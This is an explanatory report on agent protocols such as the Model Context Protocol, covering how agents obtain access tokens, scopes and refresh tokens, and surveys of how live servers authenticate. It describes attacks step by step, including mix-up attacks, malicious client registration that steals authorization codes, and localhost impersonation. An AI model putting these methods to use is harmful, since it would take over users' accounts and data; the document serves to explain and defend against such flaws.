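# Agent protocols written by AI developers, such as the Model Context Protocol, as working standards for delegation

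## What agent protocols are and how they became common practice

An agent protocol is a published set of rules for messages between an AI agent and the programs or other agents it works with. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 and which OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have since built into their own products. MCP lets a chat assistant read a person's files, query a company database or send a message. The engineers who designed it mostly wanted to stop writing the same connecting code over and over. But rules about how an agent reaches a service also affect what the agent may do there and who must agree to it first.

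A language model on its own produces text, so it can draft an email but can't send it. An agent is a language model with tools attached, and usually some form of memory. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, defines tools as functions that the agent can call to access, analyse or modify something outside itself. The application gives the model a list of tools and their descriptions. When the task seems to need a tool, the model outputs the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. The application recognises the format, passes the request to the program that can carry it out, and returns the result to the model as text. The model never accesses a file or mailbox directly, because other software always handles the request and can block it.

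Before a shared protocol existed, every pairing of an application with a service needed its own connector. Ten applications and 200 services needed 2,000 connectors, and someone had to repair each one whenever either side changed. If everyone follows one protocol, each application and each service implements it once, for a total of 210 implementations. The 201st service then needs one more implementation instead of ten. The Japanese technology outlet ITmedia's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* rightly presents this drop from multiplication to addition as an idealised case, because someone still has to write the 200 service-side programs, and applications differ in which optional parts of the protocol they support.

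### A shared drive, step by step

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the launch post, divides the work between two kinds of program. A server offers tools or data. A client is the application that runs the model and connects it to servers, such as a chat assistant or a coding tool. (The MCP documents also call this application the host, and then keep "client" for the connector inside it. The two ship as one product, so "client" can stand for both.)

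Suppose a user at a small firm opens a chat assistant and types "tidy up our shared drive". The assistant is the client, and the drive has an MCP server. Anthropic published a ready-made server for Google Drive on the day MCP launched. Suppose this one offers five tools: list_files, read_file, move_file, delete_file and share_file. The client fetches that list and gives it to the model with the user's request. The model calls list_files and receives 3,000 names. It calls read_file on some that look alike, then move_file to gather the invoices in one folder. After finding what look like duplicates, it outputs a call to delete_file.

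The message that reaches the server at that point is short. In a sample that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published with its July 2026 revision, a client calls a tool named "search" with the input "otters". The message contains little else besides the protocol version and the client's name and version. It has no field for the user's original request, so the drive's server would receive a request to delete a file and nothing about tidying.

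Delegation means letting an agent act with some of a person's or an organisation's authority. A user who asks an agent to "tidy" her firm's shared drive has probably delegated more than she noticed. "Tidy" may or may not include deleting files, and a wrong guess harms colleagues who never spoke to the agent. If she has the right to delete their files, an agent working through her account may have it too.

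Whether it does depends on the access token. To connect the assistant to the drive, the user signs in with the drive's provider and sees a consent screen listing what the application wants to do, such as view, edit or delete files. If she agrees, the authorization server (the service that asks for her permission) issues an access token, a credential that lets its holder use the server within stated limits. Those limits are set by scopes, which are named permissions attached to the token, such as files:read or files:write. With a files:read token, delete_file fails on any server that checks scopes properly, even if the model is sure the files are duplicates. AI Central's *MCP Moves From Protocol to Production*, an industry newsletter's account of early 2026, describes how Microsoft built this for its Azure cloud. The platform rejects the first anonymous request, the user logs in, and the agent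 then inherits that user's permissions. The alternative was a separate service account, often with far more power than any one employee. Inheriting the user's permissions is safer, but it doesn't limit the agent much if the user has broad rights over a shared drive.

Specifications use three words to show how binding each rule is. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers can depart from for good reason, and MAY marks an option. Under one sign-in rule in the July 2026 revision, authorization servers SHOULD return a value that identifies them, and clients MUST check that value before they exchange a sign-in code for a token. The check prevents an attacker from passing off one authorization server as another. No regulator enforces either kind of rule. Developers follow the binding ones because they want their products to work with everyone else's and want to be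 able to call them compatible.

### Who wrote the protocols

MCP began in the summer of 2024, when the Anthropic engineer David Soria Parra pitched the idea to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers. Anthropic released it on 25 November 2024. At launch, servers were programs that Anthropic's desktop application started on the user's own computer (Willison, 2024). The question of who had authorised what hardly came up, because the user had installed the server herself. The March 2025 revision added remote servers and rules on authorisation.

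That same month OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, announced its support, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division followed. AI Central's *MCP* attributes the speed of adoption partly to the licence, because the protocol was free to use and a rival that adopted it removed whatever advantage Anthropic might have gained from it. This sounds right, though the timing was also lucky, since companies were tiring of building connectors one at a time.

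Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) on 9 April 2025. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a complement to MCP, for work that one agent hands to another. Each agent lists its abilities in a file called an Agent Card. A client agent uses these cards to find a suitable remote agent and sends it a task, and the two exchange messages until the task produces an output. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* gives the example of a customer-support agent that fetches an account history through MCP, then passes the case through A2A to a billing agent with the authority to issue a refund, so the authority being used changes partway through the job. In the shared drive, a tidying agent might similarly hand the old contracts to an archiving agent run by another company.

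The distinction between the two protocols has since become less clear. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (November 2026) describes its model Claude as "delegating to" an MCP server much as it would to another agent, with long jobs running on the server while Claude works on something else.

AGENTS.md, released in August 2025, is barely a protocol; it is a text file that developers put in a software project to tell coding agents how to install the project, run its tests and format its code. The foundation that now hosts all three credits OpenAI with the release, but Osmani, in *Lesson 15*, describes a joint effort by OpenAI, Google and the coding-tool makers Amp, Cursor and Factory. Socket's *AGENTS.md gains traction as an open format for AI coding agents* traces the idea to developers' complaints in May 2025. It is therefore safer to say that OpenAI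 published the format than that OpenAI wrote it. The file does not control access, so a line that forbids deleting files works only as far as the model follows instructions.

### How many people use them, and who counted

The newest figures for MCP come from the people who run it. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) report more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits (SDKs, the code libraries developers use to build clients and servers) in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with more than 90 million in November 2025. Total downloads since launch have passed 5 billion, over 4.5 billion of them in the past year. The numbers come from public package registries for five programming languages, two of which have monthly data for only part of the period.

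Growth on that scale is hard to dismiss, but the exact numbers are less reliable than the trend. In July 2026 the MCP project put monthly downloads at close to half a billion, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gave "400M" on the same day. These can both be true if downloads had passed 400 million some time earlier. The July count also covered a different set of languages from the November one. Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* points out that the 700 million figure has not been independently verified.

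The larger problem is that downloads are a poor measure of use. Stein, who used downloads of individual server packages to estimate which tools people favour, warns that they record installations, not tool calls. A coding agent that starts on a fresh virtual machine may download the same package again, while a person who switches on a ready-made connector in Claude downloads nothing. The count therefore overstates some use and misses other use. The public server packages that Stein could match to download records had 78 million downloads in the 16 months to February 2026, fewer than the SDKs had in November 2025 alone. Private servers, clients and automated software builds presumably account for much of the difference, but nobody has published a breakdown.

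Counts of tool calls measure use more directly. ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*, a report of a talk by Soria Parra, says that Claude handled over 1.2 billion calls a month through MCP-compatible connectors as of early 2026. For ChatGPT, Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives only a ratio, reporting that users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August 2026 as in January. Without the January count, the ratio doesn't show whether the August total was large or small. A single request from a person can also produce several calls. For example, a question about tomorrow's meeting can trigger separate calls to a calendar, a mailbox, a chat service and a document store.

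Agentic AI Foundation (2025) claimed more than 10,000 published servers in December 2025. Stein, working outside the project, searched public code repositories and a registry, discarded everything that wasn't a working description of a server, and counted 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools. He also found that tools that change something, as opposed to reading or analysing it, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. In the shared drive example, this would be a shift from list_files to move_file and delete_file. The sample leans heavily towards programmers (software tools made up 90% of downloads), so the shift may be weaker among office workers.

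There is less evidence of how much the other two protocols are used. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, up from about 50 a year before, but a company can support a protocol without sending much traffic over it. According to the AGENTS.md website, over 60,000 open-source projects contain an AGENTS.md file. None of the figures for the three protocols shows which scopes users granted or how often anyone approved an action before it happened.

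They do support calling MCP a de facto standard, meaning a specification that people follow because most others do, not because a law or a formal standards body requires it. A company that sells a drive service could ignore MCP without breaking any rule, but it would then have to persuade the makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot to build a custom integration for it. The case for calling A2A a de facto standard is weaker, although IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A within five months of A2A's launch.

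### How a protocol shapes what agents may do

A protocol can include requirements, such as the check on the authorization server's identity. A client that skips this check doesn't comply. Requirements work best where other software can detect a violation. A server can reject a token that lacks the right scope, but it can't check whether the assistant showed the user a clear description of what delete_file was about to remove.

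A protocol can also make a practice easier to adopt. Supabase, a database company, had long wanted its MCP server to use elicitation, in which a server asks the user a question through the client. But the older design needed a connection that stayed open until the user answered, and Supabase's servers kept no memory between requests. Under the July 2026 revision, the server replies that it needs input, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. In the release announcement, Supabase's head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, welcomed the change because the company's tools could now confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. The revision made asking easier but did not require it. That was enough for Supabase, which already wanted to ask, but a company that saw confirmation prompts as a nuisance to its customers could leave the feature unused.

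They can also leave the choice to others, in which case the same protocol produces very different agents. In *MCP Concepts*, a developer's guide, rkalani1 writes that the host application decides which servers to connect and which permissions to grant. Stein makes a related point that autonomy depends on how someone has configured the system, not on which tools it has. His example is Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, which has a mode named "dangerously-skip-permissions". Even elicitation depends on the client, because the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) has clients declare with every request whether they can handle it, and servers must respect the answer. So two colleagues could connect their assistants to the same drive, with the same scopes, and give the same instruction to tidy up. One assistant might stop before the first delete_file call and show a list of file names,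 while the other deletes the files without review because it has no such step or its user switched it off.

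## How an agent gets access to a protected server

Neither colleague's assistant can use the shared drive until it has an access token. A client may start with only the web address of the drive's server, and MCP's authorisation procedure sets out how it then obtains a token with the user's consent. The procedure uses parts of OAuth, the framework behind the web pages where people allow one service to use their account at another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that the July 2026 revision added no new concepts to the procedure, and that its six changes mostly make explicit which program trusts which. That seems fair. Most of the difficulty comes from the number of parties. An ordinary website signs people in through two or three companies that its owners chose in advance, while a chat assistant may connect to dozens of servers that its makers have never heard of.

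### From refusal to token

The client first sends a request with no token. A protected server refuses it with status 401, the web's standard code for a missing or invalid credential. In the sample refusal in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, the reply also includes the scope the client should request, files:read, and the address of a file about the server. With this information in the reply, nobody has to configure the client for the server beforehand.

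In the next step, discovery, the client fetches the file. If the refusal gave no address, the client tries standard locations on the drive server's own domain. The file must name at least one authorization server. The client then fetches a second file from the authorization server, which lists the sign-in page, the features the server supports, and the issuer, which is the server's name for itself. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to compare the issuer with the name it used to find the second file, and to discard that file if they differ. The client therefore rejects a file on an attacker's domain that gives an honest company as its issuer.

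The comparison prevents an impostor from using someone else's name, but it can't show that the drive server is trustworthy, because each server specifies its own authorization server. An attacker who gets a user to connect to a fake drive server can specify an authorization server that he also runs, and the comparison will still succeed.

The client also needs a client ID, which identifies it to the authorization server. It can get one in three ways, and the choice largely determines which applications can connect.

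Once the client has an ID, it opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. The user signs in there, so the assistant never sees her password. She then sees the application's name and the access it is requesting, and agrees or refuses. The link to the page includes a return address (OAuth calls it the redirect URI), where the browser will deliver the result. The authorization server must display the host name of that address and check that the whole address exactly matches one the client registered. Otherwise an attacker could put his own return address into a genuine sign-in link, send it to the user and receive the result.

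The browser returns an authorization code, which the client must exchange for a token. Other software might intercept the code on its way through the browser, so MCP clients must use PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which makes the code useless to anyone except the client that requested it. Before opening the browser, the client generates a random secret and puts only a hash of it in the link. To exchange the code, the client sends the secret itself, and the authorization server hashes it and compares the two hashes. Software that intercepts the code and the hash can't work out the secret from them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also requires clients to stop if an authorization server doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

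Finally, the client resends its original request with the token attached, and the drive server answers it. Every later request needs the token too. Authorization servers SHOULD issue short-lived access tokens to limit the damage from a leak. They may also issue a refresh token, which the client can use to get new access tokens without sending the user back to the browser, so she may not see the consent page again for a long time.

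### The check on who issued the response

PKCE does not protect against an attacker who tricks the client into handing over the code. Suppose the user adds a recipe server whose owner is malicious. Her client opens the sign-in page of the recipe server's authorization server, which the attacker also runs. That page forwards her browser to the drive provider's real sign-in page, with a request in her client's name. She recognizes both the provider and the application, so she agrees. The drive provider sends a code back to her client. But the client is still signing in to the recipe server, so it sends the code and the PKCE secret to the attacker's authorization server. The attacker then exchanges them with the drive provider for a token to her drive.

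Security researchers call this a mix-up attack. The July revision's remedy is a value named iss, for issuer, which the authorization server returns with the code. Before it opens the browser, the client records which issuer it expects. When the response arrives, the client compares the two names character by character, and if they differ, it must not send the code anywhere. In the example, the client expects the recipe server's issuer, receives the drive provider's, and stops. In its post on the release candidate, Model Context Protocol attributed the change to MCP's pattern of one client with many servers, where this kind of attack is more common.

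The specification recommends that authorization servers send the iss value (a SHOULD) but does not require it. If a response arrives without iss, the client proceeds unless the authorization server it thinks it is using has announced that it sends the value. In this attack, that server belongs to the attacker, who can leave out the announcement, so the user is protected only if the drive provider sends iss. If the provider is honest but hasn't updated its sign-in software, her client can do everything right and still lose the token. The MCP project expects to change the SHOULD to a MUST in a later revision.

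### A token for one server only

An access token works for whoever holds it, so it matters how many servers accept it. Audience binding limits a token to the server it was issued for. The client includes the drive server's address in a field called `resource`, both when it sends the user to the sign-in page and when it exchanges the code. The authorization server can then record that address in the token as its audience. The drive server must check on each call that it is the token's audience, and return a 401 error if it isn't.

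Suppose the firm's drive and payroll servers share one authorization server, and someone finds a drive token in a log file. Without audience binding, the payroll server might accept the token, since it is genuine and was issued by the shared authorization server. Audience binding makes the payroll server reject the token because it was issued for the drive server.

This again relies on software outside MCP's control. MCP requires clients to send the resource field whether or not the authorization server supports it, and some authorization servers don't. An MCP server that receives a token with no audience must verify some other way that the token was meant for it, or refuse the token. A developer who leaves out this check won't notice, because legitimate tokens still work.

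### Three ways to register a client

The client ID looks like a technicality, but it determines whether a provider knows whose software is asking for its users' files.

| Method | How the client gets its ID | Who can connect | Status since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | Its developer or its user arranges one with the provider beforehand | Clients that someone has already entered with that provider | SHOULD |
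| Client ID Metadata Documents | Its developer publishes a file on the web, and the file's address is the ID | Any client whose developer controls a web domain, unless the provider restricts domains | SHOULD |
| Dynamic Client Registration | It sends its details to an open address and receives an ID at once | Practically anyone | MAY, deprecated |

Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), a client that supports all three registration methods SHOULD first use a pre-registered ID if it has one, then try a metadata document, then dynamic registration. If none of these works, it should ask the user to type in an ID.

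Pre-registration gives the provider the most control, but it requires every client to register with every provider, which is the kind of pairwise work MCP was supposed to remove. A large company can get its assistant registered with every important provider, but an individual developer with a new client probably can't.

Dynamic registration solved that problem by letting any client register, and the early specification encouraged it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) objects that open registration produces large numbers of anonymous clients, with no link to an accountable developer or organisation. Open registration also lets an attacker flood a provider with registrations.

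A more direct danger is that an attacker can also register a client. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested 119 live servers and found that 114 let anyone anonymously register a client with any return address. The attacker registers a client whose return address is his own website, receives a valid ID, and sends the victim a sign-in link that contains it. The victim signs in on the real provider's page. The authorization server correctly finds that the return address matches the registered one and sends the code to the attacker. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker wrote the link and knows the secret. Seven of the nine entries that the team obtained in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities concerned this flaw.

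Zhou and colleagues kept only the 119 servers that offered dynamic registration and that they could test from start to finish, so their finding that every server had at least one flaw doesn't extend to MCP servers in general. Accepting unvetted clients is close to the purpose of open registration, so the result is better evidence of a problem with the mechanism than of carelessness by 114 operators.

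The MCP project is phasing out dynamic registration. The March 2025 revision recommended it with a SHOULD. Model Context Protocol (2025) reduced that to a MAY in November, and Model Context Protocol (2026) listed its deprecation among the July changes. According to Model Context Protocol's list of deprecated features, it can be removed no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. It still works, and the July revision fixed some of its problems. Clients must now state whether they are web or native applications, because some authorization servers defaulted to "web" and rejected desktop programs. Clients must also keep registered credentials separate for each authorization server and never try one server's credentials on another. Gradual removal makes sense because many servers would otherwise lose their clients. Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth that Zhou and colleagues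 found, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration.

Metadata documents are the intended replacement. Carleton and Parecki (2025) proposed them for MCP in July 2025 in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*. The client's ID is a secure web address, and the file at that address lists the client's name and permitted return addresses. When the authorization server receives the ID, it fetches the file and checks that the ID inside is identical to the address. An attacker can still publish a file, but he can't add his return address to a well-known assistant's file without breaking into its maker's website. The provider can also use the domain name to decide which clients to accept. It may accept every domain or only a short list, so it can still limit access to three large assistants.

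Desktop clients can still be impersonated. They usually receive the code at localhost, an address that means "this computer", and any program on the computer can listen there. A malicious program can present the ID of a well-known client. The file behind that ID is genuine, so the consent page shows the well-known client's name. Authorization servers SHOULD add a warning when a client has only localhost return addresses, and the rule about displaying the host name also applies. Zhou and colleagues found that 72 of the 119 servers they studied didn't show the return address.

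They also found 81 that accepted sign-in requests with PKCE missing or weakened. An MCP client that follows the rules would never send such a request, but an attacker can write a sign-in link that does. In one case the authorization server also accepted an altered return address, and an attacker could combine the two faults to take over an account.

### Servers outside the procedure

Authorization is OPTIONAL in MCP, so a server's developer decides whether any of this applies. Servers that support authorization and communicate over the web SHOULD follow the procedure, but a server may check a fixed key instead, or check nothing. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) describes OAuth as mandatory for hosted servers. This is an easy mistake to make because the specification contains so many MUSTs, but they bind only developers who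 have chosen to implement authorization. A developer can reasonably leave authorization out of a server that offers public weather forecasts, for example, because the server doesn't use any user's authority.

When a server runs on the user's own computer, the client starts it as a program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the basic text channels that an operating system gives every program. Developers call this a stdio server. The authorization procedure is optional in general, but the specification says that stdio servers SHOULD NOT use it and should instead take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings that a program receives when it starts. In practice, the user often creates an API key on the drive provider's website and pastes it into the client's configuration file. No authorization server shows her a consent page for this client,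 and the key works until it expires or she cancels it.

A sensible argument for this is that a program the user installed and launched is already inside her account, so a sign-in page between two programs on the same laptop would prove little. But being inside her account gives the program broad access. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) notes that local servers run under the user's identity and inherit her file system and the client's environment. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) adds the user's position on the network to that list. So unless it is confined in some other way, such as by a container, a local drive server could open the tax returns in her documents folder and any password file her account can read. It could also contact an internal company website that trusts every machine in the office.

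Scopes don't help with any of this, because they limit only what the server can do at the drive provider. A server with a read-only key to the drive could still delete local files on the laptop where it runs.

A server can cause harm without being malicious. A tool meant to read one project folder may accept a file path from the model and fail to check that the path stays inside the folder. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) presents a system for finding such tools. The system uses a language model to trace how a path travels through the server's code, works out the smallest set of files that the tool needs, and then runs the server to test whether it returns the contents of files planted outside that set. The faults it looks for include paths that climb out of the permitted folder and filters that block a list of forbidden names but let everything else through.

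Local servers probably make up a sizeable share of MCP servers. Kraishan collected all 72,606 version records in the public MCP registry in August 2026. About 73% listed a package to download and 36% listed a remote address, with some listing both. Developers usually offer a package so that the server can run on the user's machine, but a package can also run as a web service, so the 73% isn't an exact count of local servers. In guidance cited by Zhou and colleagues, Anthropic now steers MCP towards remote services and suggests that command-line tools can often handle local jobs. That may reduce the number of local servers without reducing the exposure, since a command-line tool also runs with the user's permissions.

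### How many servers check who is calling

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues published the largest study of how live servers authenticate their callers. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines on the public internet, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one an MCP greeting, and 7,973 responded like an MCP server. Of these, 3,233 (41%) required no authentication, 2,312 (29%) used a fixed token or key, and 2,428 (30%) used OAuth. Two researchers checked 100 of the servers by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server, so the identification looks sound.

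The 41% is less alarming than it looks, because most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them. One, however, was a company's customer database, put online without authentication by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and physical addresses. The method also misses servers behind firewalls and some large delivery networks, where better-run companies tend to keep theirs.

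Padilla's newer scans, from July 2026, had a worse result, with no OAuth on 380 of 414 tested servers (92%). This figure isn't a reliable estimate for MCP as a whole, because Padilla tested only servers that completed an MCP greeting from an unknown client and excluded those that replied with an authentication error. The official procedure starts with such an error, so the method excluded many of the servers that follow it. The 92% also includes servers that use fixed keys, though Padilla reports that some of those keys were predictable or even empty.

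A more useful number from the same work is the 106 of 464 servers (23%) that let anyone call their tools without a credential on 21 July. That share is lower than Zhou and colleagues' 41%, which is odd because Padilla's selection favoured open servers. The two drew on different sources and may have measured slightly different things, since a server can show its list of tools to everyone and still require a key to call one. By 24 July, 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared, which fits the impression that many public servers are short-lived experiments.

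Kraishan scanned source code instead of live machines, checking 14,353 servers from the registry for known patterns of weakness. The scanner flagged 9.6% for exposing a network service without authentication. In a hand-checked sample, 71% of these flags were correct, which lowers the estimate to about 7%. That figure is much lower than the others largely because the total includes servers that run only locally and have no network service to protect.

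Researchers have studied fixed keys less. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that 1,210 of 18,770 servers in the official registry (6.4%) required the user to supply a secret, such as an API key, before connecting. This total again mixes local and remote servers, so it can't be used to check the 29% that Zhou and colleagues found among live remote servers.

None of these studies weights servers by use, so a drive connector with a million users counts the same as an abandoned demonstration. Zhou and colleagues, who ran the only one of these studies that tested OAuth in depth, looked for nine types of flaw. These did not include a missing audience check or a missing issuer value, the two flaws that matter most when a client deals with many servers.

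Where a server runs does seem to matter. Sohail tried 179 remote addresses and reached 76. Of the 56 that ran on Smithery, a commercial hosting platform, 53 refused callers without credentials and none was open. Of the 20 that ran elsewhere, ten refused and seven were open. The remaining connections failed. A refusal doesn't prove that the server uses the full OAuth procedure, and the sample is small and probably old. Sohail dates it to June 2025, but that date looks doubtful because it is three months before the earliest registry record in Kraishan's census. Sohail also acknowledges that security-minded developers may prefer Smithery. Still, Smithery puts a sign-in requirement in front of the servers it hosts, so a server there is protected even if its developer gave authentication no thought, when it would quite possibly be open elsewhere.

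## How permission scopes are chosen, widened and kept

Each service, rather than MCP itself, defines the scopes that limit an access token, and some scopes grant much more access than others. GitHub's MCP server uses a scope called repo, which grants full control of private code repositories. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a server for staff records with much narrower scopes, such as employees:read for looking people up and employees:write for updating an employee's mood. MCP gives clients a standard way to learn these names, so an assistant that has never come across employees:write can still request it.

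### What the client requests first

The authorisation rules set out how a client chooses which scopes to request when it first connects. A server that refuses a request for lack of a token SHOULD list the scopes the client needs, and the client SHOULD request those. If the refusal lists none, the client requests everything in `scopes_supported`, a field in the server's metadata file, which the client fetched during discovery. If that field is missing, the client leaves scopes out of its request, and the authorisation server decides what to grant.

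The Model Context Protocol also requires clients to treat the scopes listed in a refusal as authoritative for the operation, and not to assume that they match the published list. A client therefore can't use the published list to reject an excessive request. If the drive server requires files:write just to show file names, a client that follows the rules passes that request on to the user.

The fallback is safe only if `scopes_supported` is short. Suppose the drive server lists files:read, files:write and files:share in that field and doesn't name any scopes when it refuses a request. A user asks for a summary of one memo, and her client requests permission to change and share files across the whole drive. If the developer had listed only files:read, the client would have requested only that.

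Under the specification, `scopes_supported` is meant to list only the minimum scopes needed for basic functionality. But the name suggests a full inventory, so a developer who doesn't read the explanation will probably list every scope. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* includes this among common mistakes and explains that an attacker who finds a token in a log or a program's memory can then use it for far more than the original task needed, because the client requested every scope at the start.

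The same document nonetheless defends the fallback on the grounds that a general-purpose client doesn't know enough to choose between scopes, so the authorization server and the user should decide during consent. A chat assistant can't easily tell which of a payroll system's 30 scopes it needs to answer a question about holiday pay. But the user is a weak safeguard, because she sees the consent page before the agent has done anything and doesn't know what the task will need either. If the page offers only a single yes or no, she also can't remove the scopes that look excessive.

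Some developers have asked for a way to limit the scopes a client requests. One complained to Drupal (2026), which makes software for building websites, that an MCP client had signed in with every available scope, and asked for a setting to restrict them. A few months later, *Add ScopeSelectorDelegate to enhance OAuth options for scope filtering* (halllo, 2026) proposed an addition to one of MCP's code libraries that lets a client request a subset of the scopes a server advertises. A client can already do this without breaking a binding rule, because the order for choosing scopes is only a recommendation (a "SHOULD"), but its developer has to write the code.

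### How the set of scopes grows

A client gets further permissions through step-up authorization. When it makes a call that its token lacks a scope for, the server refuses with status 403, the web's standard code for insufficient permission, and lists the scopes the call needs. The server SHOULD list them all at once so that the user doesn't have to visit the consent page several times for one operation. The client then requests a new token and, if the user agrees, retries the call.

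This exchange appears in SEP-835, one of the Specification Enhancement Proposals through which MCP changes. *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that OpenAI's instructions for building MCP servers described the exchange differently.

The client calculates its new request as follows:

*new request = scopes requested before ∪ scopes in the new refusal*

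The symbol ∪ means union, so the result contains every scope that is in either set. The earlier specification didn't state this rule, and Soormally ran into the consequences when he connected an example client from MCP's official TypeScript library to his staff-records server. The client obtained employees:read and looked people up. When it tried to update someone's mood, the server refused and listed employees:write. The library then replaced the old scope with the new one instead of adding it, so the new token could write but not read. The next read failed, the client swapped the scopes back, and the cycle repeated, with the browser opening for consent each time.

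Under the guidance at the time, the server was supposed to prevent this by repeating the scopes the client already had. Soormally argued that this was backwards, because a server can identify what each operation needs but may keep no record of the scopes a client has accumulated. He works for a company that sells MCP server software and would rather not track clients, but his argument is sound regardless. The July 2026 revision adopted the division of work he argued for, and Descope, a company that sells sign-in software, attributes the union rule to SEP-2350.

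In the shared drive, the set might grow like this if the user agrees every time:

| The user's request | What the server refuses | Scopes in the refusal | Scopes the client then requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What's in our shared drive?" | The first request, sent without a token | files:read | files:read |
| "Put the invoices in one folder" | move_file | files:write | files:read, files:write |
| "Share that folder with our accountant" | share_file | files:share | files:read, files:write, files:share |

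After the second request, the agent can probably delete files as well as move them, because a developer may well put both operations under files:write. The user approved that scope so the agent could gather some invoices. The next morning she asks about the meeting notes, which needs only files:read, but her client still holds a token for all three scopes.

The server's developer also affects how fast the set of scopes grows. When a server refuses a call for lack of permission, Model Context Protocol's security guidance allows it to list only the scopes the call needs, but recommends adding related scopes that people commonly use together. The guidance also permits adding any scopes the developer expects the client to need soon. This is hard to reconcile with its list of mistakes, which includes bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts. Presumably the extra scopes are acceptable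 if they relate to the task, but the server never receives the user's request, so its developer has to guess what the task is.

### Whether a client ever gives a scope back

The authorisation rules never require a client to give up a scope. Each step-up combines the scopes already requested with the new ones, so the request never shrinks. If a user shares one folder with an accountant, files:share stays in the set for as long as the client keeps its record of requested scopes, even if she never shares anything again.

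A scope that the user refused may also reappear in a later request. Authorization servers may grant only some of the requested scopes, so a user might be able to allow writing and refuse sharing. The specification's step-up procedure starts from the scopes that the client previously *requested*, which would put files:share back on the next consent page, but elsewhere the specification refers to scopes previously *granted*, which would leave it out. The security guidance advises clients to remember recent refusals so that they don't keep asking, but the two wordings still lead to different requests.

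A careful client could drop scopes voluntarily, and under the guidance, servers should accept tokens with fewer scopes. But *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, notes that OAuth gives a token's holder no way to narrow it. The client has to get a narrower token from the authorization server, and the wider one still works until it expires or someone revokes it.

Revoking permission is also awkward for the user. If one token covers every permission, cancelling it interrupts every job that depends on it. A user who regrets allowing sharing may leave that permission in place because she wants the agent to keep filing invoices.

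### Access after the user has left

A client keeps its accumulated scopes only as long as it can renew its access token, which a refresh token lets it do without the user. Dawson (2026), in *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance* (proposal SEP-2207), explains that some authorization servers issue refresh tokens according to their own policy, while others issue them only if the client requests the `offline_access` scope. In February 2026, major clients, including Claude, Cursor and VS Code, weren't explicitly requesting this scope because it was unclear whether a given authorization server supported or expected it. Dawson warned that such inconsistency could force users to sign in frequently.

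The `offline_access` scope affects only how long the client can keep its access, not what it can do on the drive, so Dawson argued that the drive server should not require it. Under the July 2026 revision, servers SHOULD NOT include it in a refusal or in `scopes_supported`. A client MAY add it if the authorization server advertises it, but MUST NOT assume that it will receive a refresh token. The proposal doesn't require the client to find out first whether the user wants it to keep access while she is away, and it doesn't limit how long a refresh token lasts.

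The proposal also relies on clients to describe themselves honestly. Authorization servers can use a client's published details to decide whether to issue a refresh token, and Dawson acknowledges that a malicious client could claim to support refresh tokens to get long-lived access. The proposal leaves further checks, such as a list of trusted domains, to the authorization server's operator.

Suppose the user approves all three drive scopes at 5 p.m., tells the agent to finish tidying, and goes home. With a refresh token, her client can read, move and share files all night, unless it stops to ask her to approve individual calls. If the agent needs a fourth scope, it normally has to wait until morning or do without, because someone has to agree to it. So developers of overnight agents have a reason to collect scopes before the user leaves, including ones the agent may never need. The Agentic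 AI Foundation gives long-running work as the reason for both the union rule and the guidance on refresh tokens.

A service may also want to confirm that the user is still present before a risky call, even when the token already has the right scope. According to WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, MCP has no standard way to request this check. A server could misuse step-up authorization for it, but that would give the client extra permission that the check doesn't require.

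### Which files, how many and for what purpose

The files:write scope lets an agent write files, but the server determines whether a scope can also limit *which* files. A developer could create a separate scope for one folder, and the specification lets a server determine the required scopes from the details of a call. The drive server could accept files:write for ordinary documents and require contracts:write for anything in the contracts folder. But the developer has to define these divisions in advance, and a firm with hundreds of folders would need a very long list of scopes.

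Limiting *how many* files is harder. The same `files:write` token works for one move or for 3,000. A server could refuse more than fifty deletions a day, but it would have to set that rule itself, because a scope in MCP is only a name, with no standard field for a quantity. Limiting purpose is harder still, because the server receives only the calls, and these can be identical for "delete the duplicates" and "delete the old contracts".

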